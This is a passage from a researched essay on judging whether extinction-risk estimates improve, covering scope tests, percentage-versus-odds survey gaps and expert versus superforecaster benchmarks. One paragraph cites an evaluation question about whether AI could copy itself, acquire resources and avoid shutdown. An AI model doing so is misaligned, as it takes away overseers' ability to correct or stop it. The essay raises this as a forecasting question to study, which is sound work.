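Tetlock and colleagues had more data on two other subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Forecasts rose by an average of 4 percentage points from the 5-year to the 10-year horizon, and by another 8 from the 10-year to the 25-year horizon. The researchers had told everyone that cumulative risk can't fall over time, so the rise alone is weak evidence of good judgment. The size of the increases fitted the compounding formula better than simple addition, but most people who started at 10% or higher raised their forecasts too little. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula, although expertise made no significant difference in a regression across both subjects.

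A person can fail this test and still make a good long-range forecast. According to the paper, someone who starts too high and then adjusts too little may end up close to the truth by accident.

### How much response is enough?

The test for losses comes from environmental economics. Economists can't look up the price of a remote coastline that most people will never visit, so they use contingent valuation surveys, which ask people how much they would pay to protect it. In one notorious result, people offered about the same amount to protect 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds.

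Such surveys could put a price on the damage from an oil spill, so a lot of money depended on whether they were credible. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a defence of the method, notes that the criticism included research sponsored by Exxon, and testimony by Daniel Kahneman and several prominent economists on behalf of oil and chemical companies. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) set up an expert panel. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* credits the panel with the requirement that became known as the scope test. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) quote the panel as saying it would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult".

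The panel's word "inadequate" caused problems for decades. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) complain that the standard test checks only whether the response is statistically significant. If people offered $50 to save 2,000 birds and $52 to save 200,000, a large enough survey would pass. They found that the vast majority of studies didn't provide the data needed to judge the size of the response, and only three did.

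They preferred an adding-up test, which checks whether the amounts people would pay for the parts of a programme add up to what they would pay for the whole. Chapman's team, whose survey was among those they judged inadequate, disagreed. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, also objected, and asked instead whether the response was large enough to matter economically. The measure is scope elasticity, roughly the percentage change in payment for each 1% change in the amount protected. An elasticity of 1 means that payment grows in proportion to the amount protected. At 0.1, protecting ten times as many birds would raise the payment by only 26%.

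Real surveys are often near the bottom of that range. In *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) reviewed 111 studies and found that 49% of those from 1987–2001 failed a scope test, as did 59% of those from 2001–2016. Of the 21 studies that allowed a proper calculation, 12 had elasticities below 0.2 and only three had elasticities above 0.5. Burrows and colleagues suspect that people are partly paying for a "warm glow", the pleasant feeling of having contributed, and would pay about the same for it however many birds there are.

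That is probably part of the explanation, but a low elasticity doesn't prove it. Someone with $50 to spare can't offer a hundred times more for a hundred times as many birds. People might also care most about keeping the species alive, which saving the first few thousand birds would achieve, or doubt that the larger programme would work. Experts have not settled the question. Whitehead recounts a dispute over the adding-up test that was still going in 2020, when Desvousges and his co-authors replied to one comment with a list of 12 mistakes in it. The OECD says contingent valuation is still controversial, and Chung (2025), writing about the Amazon rainforest, calls scope insensitivity a persistent challenge.

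It is hard to say how quickly concern should grow with the number of deaths. If every death counts equally and a person is neutral about risk, a threat to 8,000 times as many people deserves 8,000 times the concern. If the last survivors matter more because the whole human future depends on them, it deserves even more. Not everyone accepts that the last survivors matter more. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, note that some ethical theories count extinction as bad only insofar as it causes suffering, while others rank it among the worst possible outcomes because of the lost future.

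An evaluator can call only a few answers plainly wrong. The clearest case is concern that falls as the risk grows, such as giving more priority to a threat to one city than to an equally likely threat to everyone on Earth. It is also wrong for people to contradict themselves by insisting that all lives count equally and then setting priorities as if they didn't.

### What people say about extinction

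Coleman and colleagues ran the most direct test of this for extinction, in five studies. The first surveys covered 185 people in the United States and 143 in China. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% in the US and 15% in China. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the US and 40% in China, and 71% of the Americans required a higher probability than they had estimated.

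This wasn't because they thought extinction was harmless or unavoidable. About two-thirds of respondents said it would be bad, roughly a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad, and 92% of the Americans said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. They thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this, compared with the 2% they believed it was spending. Yet when another US sample ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

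Some respondents hadn't connected their answers. When asked about extinction on its own in the first US survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. But 71% of the same sample had set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third did both.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 US participants, half first said how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. Then everyone answered the same question about extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median required probability for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. The share of people whose required probability was higher than their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%.

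But their priorities barely changed. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise issues such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), people averaged 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers take this as some evidence that people don't set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be to take priority.

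This seems right, but the experiment was a weaker test than it looks. The city question moved only about one person in eight across their own threshold. If each of those people had shifted by two points towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by only 0.25, which is consistent with the data. Participants may also have lowered the second number simply because they had just written one for a much smaller disaster and knew the next ought to be lower.

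In the other experiment, researchers gave some of the 568 participants 10–15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be and adding up the results. The trainees worked through examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that would kill thousands, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. They were then told to apply the method to extinction. The median required probability hardly differed (22% without training, 20% with it), and priorities didn't differ. However, the estimated probability of extinction was 12% without training and 5% with it.

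Nobody had predicted that the trained group would give a lower estimate than the control group, 5% compared with 12%. The lower estimates made extinction prevention look less urgent by participants' own standards, as the share whose required probability exceeded their estimate rose from 61% to 77%. It is impossible to say whether the training improved the estimates. The trained group's 5% matches what untrained Americans said in the earlier surveys, so the control group's 12% may be the unusual figure.

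One experiment halved the required probability and the other more than halved the estimate, but priorities didn't change in either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, though they don't rule out that people rely on their beliefs to some extent. The trained participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, or people may already have been using something like it.

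### What strict proportionality would demand

The world has about eight billion people, 8,000 times as many as a city of one million. If only the expected number of deaths matters, the probability that makes extinction the top priority should be 8,000 times lower than the probability that does so for the city. Even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should have a threshold for extinction of 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. The median extinction threshold after the city question was 9.5%, 760 times higher, so no possible answer about the city could make it proportional.

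The calculation assumes, though, that the same effort would remove the same fraction of either risk, so it doesn't show that most people are irrational. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask in detail about this assumption, and someone might believe that we could reduce the risk of extinction in principle but have little idea how, or that extinction is bound to happen eventually.

Counting expected deaths also doesn't necessarily make extinction the top priority. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people over a century comes to 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year. By comparison, about 60 million people die every year, and many of them could have lived longer with better healthcare. A respondent who ranks healthcare first may therefore be right if only these deaths count. The case for putting extinction first is much stronger if the lives of future generations also count, but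 ethical theories disagree about whether they do.

Other defences reject expected value altogether. A respondent may think that people suffering now have a stronger claim than people who might be harmed later, or that society can't trade away its duties to its present members for a small change in probability. Coleman and colleagues say they did not rigorously examine such views. A respondent could also be risk-averse in a particular way, preferring the near-certainty of doing some good through hospitals to a small chance of saving everyone.

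Not every alternative to expected value supports the respondents' answers. The researchers mention a "lexical" precautionary principle, under which no quantity of ordinary losses can outweigh a catastrophe. Applied to extinction, it would give prevention more priority than expected value does. A person who is averse to the worst outcomes, rather than to wasted effort, would also tend to give prevention more priority. The respondents' answers may be defensible, but a defence based on caution needs to specify what they are being cautious about.

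### Does worry have to be proportional too?

All of this concerns priority. Worry is a feeling, and it is much less obvious that a feeling should follow arithmetic.

Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object has the quality that the emotion responds to. Fear fits danger, and grief fits loss. One argument for proportionality is that more fear should then fit more danger, so someone who is terrified of flying but indifferent to nuclear war is making a mistake. But this only supports fearing greater dangers more, not fearing them in proportion to their size. Human feelings have an upper limit, so nobody who is moderately afraid for a city can be 8,000 times as afraid for the world, and it would be strange to call that a mistake.

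It is debatable whether a larger risk should even cause more worry than a smaller one. Suppose a parent's child is having an operation tomorrow with a 1% risk of death, and the parent also believes there is a 1% risk of human extinction. Extinction would kill the child and everyone else, so by the standard for setting priorities it is the worse risk. Yet few people would say the parent ought to worry more about extinction that night. One explanation is that worry should depend on closeness and personal ties as well as the size of the risk. Another is that the parent's worry doesn't fit the dangers, but we forgive it because it is natural and keeps them at the child's bedside.

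The second explanation distinguishes whether worry fits the risk from whether it is useful. If worrying about extinction keeps someone awake and doesn't lead them to do anything, they have a good reason to worry less that has nothing to do with how dangerous the world is. Learning to relax would improve their life without correcting any error about the risk.

Unequal worry about equal risks is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Many surveys also couldn't detect an 8,000-fold increase in worry, because they measure feelings on a scale from 1 to 7, where answers can differ by at most a factor of seven.

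### A steeper slope can come from either end

Tests of scope measure the relationship between answers, so they don't show which answer should change. The regular forecasters gave the Assad regime a 40% chance of falling in three months and a 41% chance in six. To match a constant hazard, they could have either raised the six-month figure to 64% or lowered the three-month figure to 23%. The first correction would have made them much more confident that the regime was about to fall, and the second much less.

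The organisers of the weekend course can run into the same problem. Suppose participants begin by rating their concern at 6 out of 10 both for a threat to one city and for an equally likely threat to all of humanity. In one version of the course, they learn what extinction would mean and finish at 6 for the city and 9 for humanity. In another, they learn to keep smaller disasters in perspective and finish at 3 and 6. Both versions get the same score because both groups now rate the larger threat three points higher than the smaller one, but only the first version made participants more concerned about extinction.

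## What does it mean if the answer changes with the question format?

Format invariance means giving the same answer when the same question comes in another form. Testing for it is the opposite of a scope test, because the risk stays the same and the wording changes. A participant who puts extinction at 5% should say "1 in 20" when asked for odds. This is a stricter test than the repeat test that Mellers and colleagues describe, in which doctors judged some heart-failure cases twice but read the same case both times.

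To score it, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be one person's answers in two formats. The gap between them, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is

$$g = \left|\log_{10} p_1 - \log_{10} p_2\right|.$$

An evaluator can calculate the gap between the two answers, measured in powers of ten, without knowing the right answer. At least one of the answers must be wrong by at least half the gap. If someone says 1% in one format and 1 in 10,000 in the other, the gap is two powers of ten, so at least one answer is off by a factor of ten or more. But the right answer could still be either of these, between them, or outside that range.

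### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Responses to a survey attached to the 2022 tournament failed this test badly. The organisers asked 912 college graduates about the same extinction risks as the specialists and superforecasters. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the estimates of the two tournament groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls first wondering whether the organisers had learned anything from asking the superforecasters and specialists.

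The researchers then asked the same people a different question. They listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Percentage question | 1-in-X question with examples | Ratio |
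|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For extinction from any cause, the two medians differ by 5.9 orders of magnitude, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 800. Extinction is 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning if the 5% median is right, and 50 times less likely than that death if the other is.

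Medians can exaggerate how much a group has changed its mind, though. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by Spencer Greenberg, each with over 200 people from the online platform Mechanical Turk. The wording was identical, but one median was 1% and the other was 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million. This could happen if opinion is split. If 101 people say 1% and 100 say 1 in 10 million, the median is 1%, but it falls by a factor of 100,000 if one person switches from the higher answer to the lower. An evaluator therefore needs to look at the gap between each person's answers as well as the medians.

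The institute resurveyed people it had already surveyed, so a difference between samples is a less likely explanation for its result. But it changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and everyone had already answered once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changed the answers.

### Why might the numbers differ so much?

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers already in mind. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that people mostly see percentages between about 1 and 99, for example in election forecasts, and see odds in connection with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible would then choose a number that sounds low in each format, perhaps 2% as a percentage and 1 in a million as odds.

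Karger gives an example of someone who seems to use a number to express an attitude. The hosts of a New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger retells it, Khan said she was optimistic, then put the risk at about 15%.

Percentages may also feel smaller than the equivalent odds. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis (2023)*, people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". A respondent with a faint worry might therefore be comfortable writing 5% but hesitate to write 1 in 20. This fits the direction of the institute's result, although the effect would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 750,000 by itself. The paper suggests frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing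 "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which the institute's list of examples required people to do.

Rounding could matter a great deal for small probabilities. If people answer in whole percentages, the smallest number they can give above zero is 1%. People who think the event is possible are reluctant to answer 0%, and some surveys explicitly rule that answer out for them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)*, a survey of AI researchers and the public, defines 0% as certainty that something will never occur. A respondent who believes the risk is 1 in a million and rounds up to 1% overstates it by a factor of 10,000.

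The answer options can force the same error. In a 2015 study by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest option was 1%, with the label "No chance, almost no chance". Greenberg's list had 18 options, six of them below 1%. But rounding doesn't explain every high estimate. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, as you would expect if people were rounding, but the median was about 15%, which is too high to be a rounded version of 1 in a million.

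Some high answers may come from people who write 50% when they mean "I have no idea". Suppose nine people answer 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 50 and 50%, and the last three are only expressing ignorance. The median is 5% with them and 1.5% without them. That would be a serious distortion in most surveys, but it is tiny compared with the institute's gap. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* tries to prevent this distortion by telling respondents that 50% means an event is as likely as not. The coin on the institute's list may have had the same effect by accident, since it showed people what an answer of 1 in 2 means.

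Some direct evidence suggests that the listed examples mattered. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger says they may be badly miscalibrated, or they may be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are trying to say the risk is very low, their answer only ranks extinction as less likely than anything else on the list. They would probably have chosen 1 in 10 billion if the list had ended there, which would mean that the researchers' choice of examples determined the number.

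Examples can also make answers more accurate, and they don't always lower them. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably deadlier and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger doesn't know whether examples help on average. Lightning is also an unusually good comparison for bee stings, and it is much harder to think of a well-measured event that resembles human extinction.

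### An experiment that would separate the causes

The obvious next step is to vary the format and the examples independently, and to assign people to the four versions at random.

| Format | Examples shown | Answers if the format causes the gap | Answers if the examples cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | None | High | High |
| Percentage | Rare events | High | Low |
| 1-in-X | None | Low | High |
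| 1-in-X | Rare events | Low | Low |

The institute compared only the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations predict the same result. The middle rows would distinguish between them, and if both causes matter, those groups should fall somewhere between the extremes. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about the likely result. One expected the rare examples to have most of the effect, while another expected the odds format to produce low answers even with minimal examples. Commenters also suggested a 1-in-X version that uses only fairly common events as examples, such as a die landing on five or dying in a car accident over a lifetime.

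Further versions could test the other mechanisms. To measure rounding, researchers could ask for a power-of-ten range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, before asking for an exact figure. They could add a "no idea" button and see how many fewer people answer 50%. They could also change the rarest example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million and then to 1 in 10 billion. If the answers fall each time, they mostly show where people rank extinction among the listed examples.

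All of this would show what causes the gap, but not which answer is better. To find that out, researchers would need to ask the same people questions with known frequencies, like the one about bee stings. Karger describes an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about low probabilities were producing more accurate answers than others. It had only a few hundred people's forecasts at the time, and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. Even if one format were clearly the most accurate for bee stings, it might not be the best for extinction, which has no annual rate to look up. He suggests working up to extinction through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where a base rate exists but is less relevant.

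### Does expertise protect?

Experts are probably less sensitive to format than the public, but nobody had tested this on the tournament's participants when Karger gave the interview in 2024. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect for specialists because most already had considered views, and for superforecasters because they are more fluent with probabilities. The employee also said the team had spent little time on this effect when designing the tournament and was surprised by its size.

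Even a smaller effect could reverse the tournament's best-known finding, that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters. One commenter imagined that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the specialists' by four. The median estimates for extinction from any cause would then fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000 for the superforecasters, and from 6% to about 1 in 167,000 for the specialists.

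Surveys of AI researchers show that technical expertise doesn't make people immune to wording. The research group AI Impacts asked in two ways when machines would be able to do all human work. Researchers gave later dates when the question was about automating every occupation than when it was about every task, which surprised the survey's authors. An occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. (Respondents may have thought there is more to a job than its tasks, in which case the questions weren't equivalent.)

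Questions about extinction may also not be equivalent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)*, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years. Because the last two questions are narrower than the first, an evaluator should accept lower answers to them as coherent, but not higher ones.

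In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the question format affected whether people seemed to have changed their minds, which is a more awkward problem for debiasing programmes. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)* compares the answers of 49 researchers who had also taken part in 2016. Some questions fixed a year and asked how likely human-level AI was by then, while others fixed a probability and asked for the year. The fixed-year answers had shifted between the surveys by more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.03$), but the fixed-probability answers showed no sign of a shift ($p = 0.86$). With so few people, the contrast may itself be chance. Still, if the survey had used only one type of question, the choice of type would have determined whether it reported a change of opinion.

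Agreement between surveys can be misleading if they all use the same format. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher gave a 2% probability to human-level AI having an effect as bad as human extinction, compared with 5% in an earlier survey. Both figures came from percentage questions, so their apparent stability may depend on the format. Ordinary Americans also answered in percentages when they gave 5% for extinction from all causes in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues. Their answer matches the institute's first result but isn't evidence for or against its second.

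### Measuring the gap before and after a course

The organisers of the weekend course could check whether their teaching makes participants' estimates depend less on the question format. Before the course, they would ask each participant for a percentage and for 1-in-X odds, ideally some days apart and in random order. They would repeat both questions afterwards with the same examples, then compare the gap between each person's two answers, on a log scale, before and after the course. They would need to count answers of zero separately, because zero has no logarithm.

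Suppose two groups start with identical answers and take different versions of the course:

| | Both groups before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage question | 1% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1-in-X question | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Gap in orders of magnitude | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both groups cut the gap between their answers in the two formats from five orders of magnitude to one, so they get the same score. But Group A did it by raising its lower estimate and Group B by lowering its higher one. In either format, Group A now thinks extinction is 10,000 times as likely as Group B does, so at least one group must have moved towards a badly wrong answer.

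If the organisers had asked only for percentages, they would have concluded that Group A learned nothing and that Group B became far less worried. If they had asked only for odds, they would have seen Group A's estimate rise by a factor of 10,000 and Group B's stay the same. So a course can look alarming, reassuring or useless depending on the question format, which its organisers may never have thought about.

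A smaller gap doesn't always mean better judgment. Participants could quickly learn that 5% is 1 in 20 and convert their first answer from memory. Their gap would fall to zero even if they had chosen 5% arbitrarily. Asking different people in each format would prevent this, but the organisers could then compare only the groups, not each person's answers. It also wouldn't detect participants who had memorised the lecturer's number.

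### Why not average the two answers?

If neither format is clearly better, it is tempting to split the difference. The trouble is that there are several ways to do this, and for the institute's two medians they give wildly different results:

| What is averaged | Result |
|---|---|
| The probabilities, 5% and 1 in 15 million | 2.5% |
| Their logarithms | About 1 in 17,000 |
| The X in 1-in-X, 20 and 15 million | About 1 in 7.5 million |

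Averaging the probabilities almost ignores the odds answer, and averaging the Xs in "1 in X" almost ignores the percentage answer. Averaging the logarithms gives both answers equal weight, but it assumes that the two formats are wrong by equal factors in opposite directions, and there is no evidence for that. The result also depends on how many questions of each format the organisers happen to include. With two odds questions that both got 1 in 15 million and one percentage question that got 5%, it would fall to about 1 in 165,000.

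Publishing both answers is less satisfying but more honest. Karger suggests that anyone who uses such estimates in a model should add uncertainty, because the numbers may reflect how researchers asked the question as well as what people believed.

### When there may be no number to find

Many participants may not have a probability of human extinction in mind, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do and that a bad format distorts it. People can work out the odds of winning a lottery by counting the combinations, and others can check the arithmetic, but most people have never done anything comparable for extinction. They may believe only that it is unlikely but possible, which is compatible with both 5% and 1 in 15 million. If so, the question format helps produce the number they give, and that number doesn't measure an estimate they already had.

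Comparisons may reveal more of what people believe. The organisers could ask whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a given person's death by lightning. Anyone who answers "more likely" has committed to a probability above 1 in 300,000 without naming one, and further comparisons could narrow the range. If someone can't answer even these questions, or changes their answer whenever the order changes, the organisers should record that they have no stable estimate.

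Estimates of relative risk may also change less with the question format than estimates of absolute risk do. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when the institute asked for percentages and 50% when it asked for odds, even though both medians were more than half a million times lower in the odds question. These are ratios of group medians, so they don't show that individuals were consistent. But people may have had some view of AI's share of the danger without a settled view of how large the danger was.

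A participant with no prior estimate can still learn something from the course. The evidence may support a figure near 5%, or one far below it, whether or not the participant had ever thought about the question. But the 1% that such a participant wrote on Saturday morning wasn't a belief the course could correct, so the move to 5% by Sunday evening doesn't measure how much their opinion changed.

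## Whose estimates could serve as the standard?

People who can't estimate a risk themselves can use the estimate of someone better informed. Hardly any patients work out their own risk of dying under anaesthetic, for example; they ask the anaesthetist. A debiasing programme could similarly use the median estimate of extinction risk from a group of well-informed people as its benchmark, and score participants by how close their estimates are to it.

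There is a good case for using the median of specialists' estimates as the standard. Specialists know how a pandemic spreads or what a nuclear war would do to harvests, and they have already heard objections that would take a newcomer months to find. Taking the median also cancels out some individual mistakes, and it can be used now, without waiting until 2100.

How accurate does the benchmark have to be? Measure distances in powers of ten, so that 1% and 10% are one unit apart. Suppose the benchmark is off from the true risk by $e$, and a participant's distance from the benchmark falls from $d_1$ to $d_2$. The participant's error was at least $d_1 - e$ before and is at most $d_2 + e$ now, so improvement is certain only if

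$$d_1 - d_2 > 2e.$$

The participant has to get closer to the benchmark by more than twice the benchmark's own error, $e$. This is easy for anaesthetics, because hospitals count the deaths and $e$ is tiny. For extinction nobody knows $e$, but the disagreement among well-informed groups gives a lower limit on it.

### What the tournament asked and found

The best-documented source of such estimates is the XPT. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the XPT's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophes, while warning that they may be wrong.

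The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (An earlier summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar must have swapped these numbers, because it gives 80 superforecasters but lists 88 answering the questions on AI.) The experts included AI researchers from universities and companies, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study extinction risk in general.

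Over four stages, participants forecast alone, discussed the questions with others of their own type, and then argued in mixed groups, with chances to revise their forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. They couldn't pay for accuracy about 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000.

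| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The expert figures in the AI rows come from only about 30 AI specialists. The AI figures are also old, because everyone stopped updating their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

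The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But for extinction from either cause, the experts' estimates were between seven and eight times the superforecasters', as the bottom two rows show. This suggests that the groups differed about something more general than AI, such as how easily humanity could die out. Individual answers also suggest this, since people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks too, a pattern that knowledge of machine learning wouldn't explain.

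### Why didn't four months of argument help?

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for support for what they already believed. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how worried the others were.

The second finding is what you would expect from people who mostly talk to others who agree with them. The first is harder to interpret, because even an unbiased person who thinks AI will become dangerous late and suddenly should make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

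There are also more ordinary explanations. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained about the format. One had a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed too slow for such complicated subjects. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

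### A second attempt with 22 people

The institute tested these objections in April and May 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were likely to put it above 10%. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

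Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to anything the sceptics had said. The sceptics' highest final estimate was 2%, and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%.

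The final medians differ by a factor of 167. This says little about how divided informed people are in general, because the researchers picked participants who disagreed. What matters is that the gap survived so much discussion, which makes lack of effort a poor explanation. So is simple misunderstanding, since each side could list the other's main arguments in roughly the terms the other side used. (Some participants still felt misunderstood, and repeating an argument isn't the same as grasping why someone finds it convincing.)

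Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Take one pair of participants from opposite sides:

| | Now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
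|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Sceptic | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

The pair would move further apart if the answer were yes and closer together if it were no. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each outcome by how likely the pair thought it was, and expected the answer to close only about one point of a gap of almost 23. There may be better questions that nobody thought of, but this one came from a list of about 250 ideas.

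The two sides agreed much more on questions about the period beyond 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by then AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They also gave similar chances of AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe drop in wellbeing in the next thousand years.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
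|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.) Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the danger comes. An evaluator who uses the sceptics' estimates as the standard will conclude that participants should be fairly relaxed about AI if the question ends in 2100, but quite concerned if it ends in 3023.

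The groups gave different dates because they started from different assumptions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. Specialists can't look up which starting point is right, so knowing more about AI might not settle the disagreement.

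### The same change, two verdicts

A programme might lower its participants' median estimate of extinction risk this century from 5% to 1%. The table shows how the programme would score against each tournament group's estimate and against two averages of those estimates.

| Benchmark | Distance at 5% | Distance at 1% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (1%) | 0.70 | 0.00 | Much better |
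| Experts (6%) | 0.08 | 0.78 | Much worse |
| Geometric mean of the two (2.4%) | 0.31 | 0.39 | Slightly worse |
| Ordinary average of the two (3.5%) | 0.15 | 0.54 | Worse |

The programme reduced error by 0.70 units measured against the first benchmark and increased it by 0.70 measured against the second. Any change between 1% and 6% would have equal and opposite effects on the two measures, because the distances from an estimate in that range to the two groups always add up to $\log_{10} 6 = 0.78$. The weekend course, which moved people from 1% to 5%, increased error by 0.70 against the first benchmark and reduced it by 0.70 against the second.

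Averaging the two groups' estimates has the same drawback as averaging across question formats, because the result depends on the kind of average used. It also gives the groups equal weight, which is itself a judgment about whom to trust.

The midpoint between 5% and 1% on a logarithmic scale is 2.2%, so the programme improved the median if the true risk is below 2.2% and made it worse if it is higher. The requirement from the start of this argument leads to the same conclusion. The participants moved 0.70 units closer to the superforecasters, so improvement is guaranteed only if the superforecasters' estimates are off by less than a factor of 2.2. But the two groups' medians differ by a factor of 6, so at least one median must be off by a factor of 2.4 or more.

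For some programmes, the benchmarks give the same result. In the experiment on expected value, the median was 12% without training and 5% with it. The lower figure is closer to both groups' estimates, and it is an improvement as long as the true risk is below about 7.7%. So expert opinion can be useful for judging people who start well outside the range of the experts' disagreement, but not those who start inside it, where the American public's answers to percentage questions tend to be.

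### Reasons to distrust both groups

Choosing between the benchmarks would be easier if only one group had obvious reasons to be wrong.

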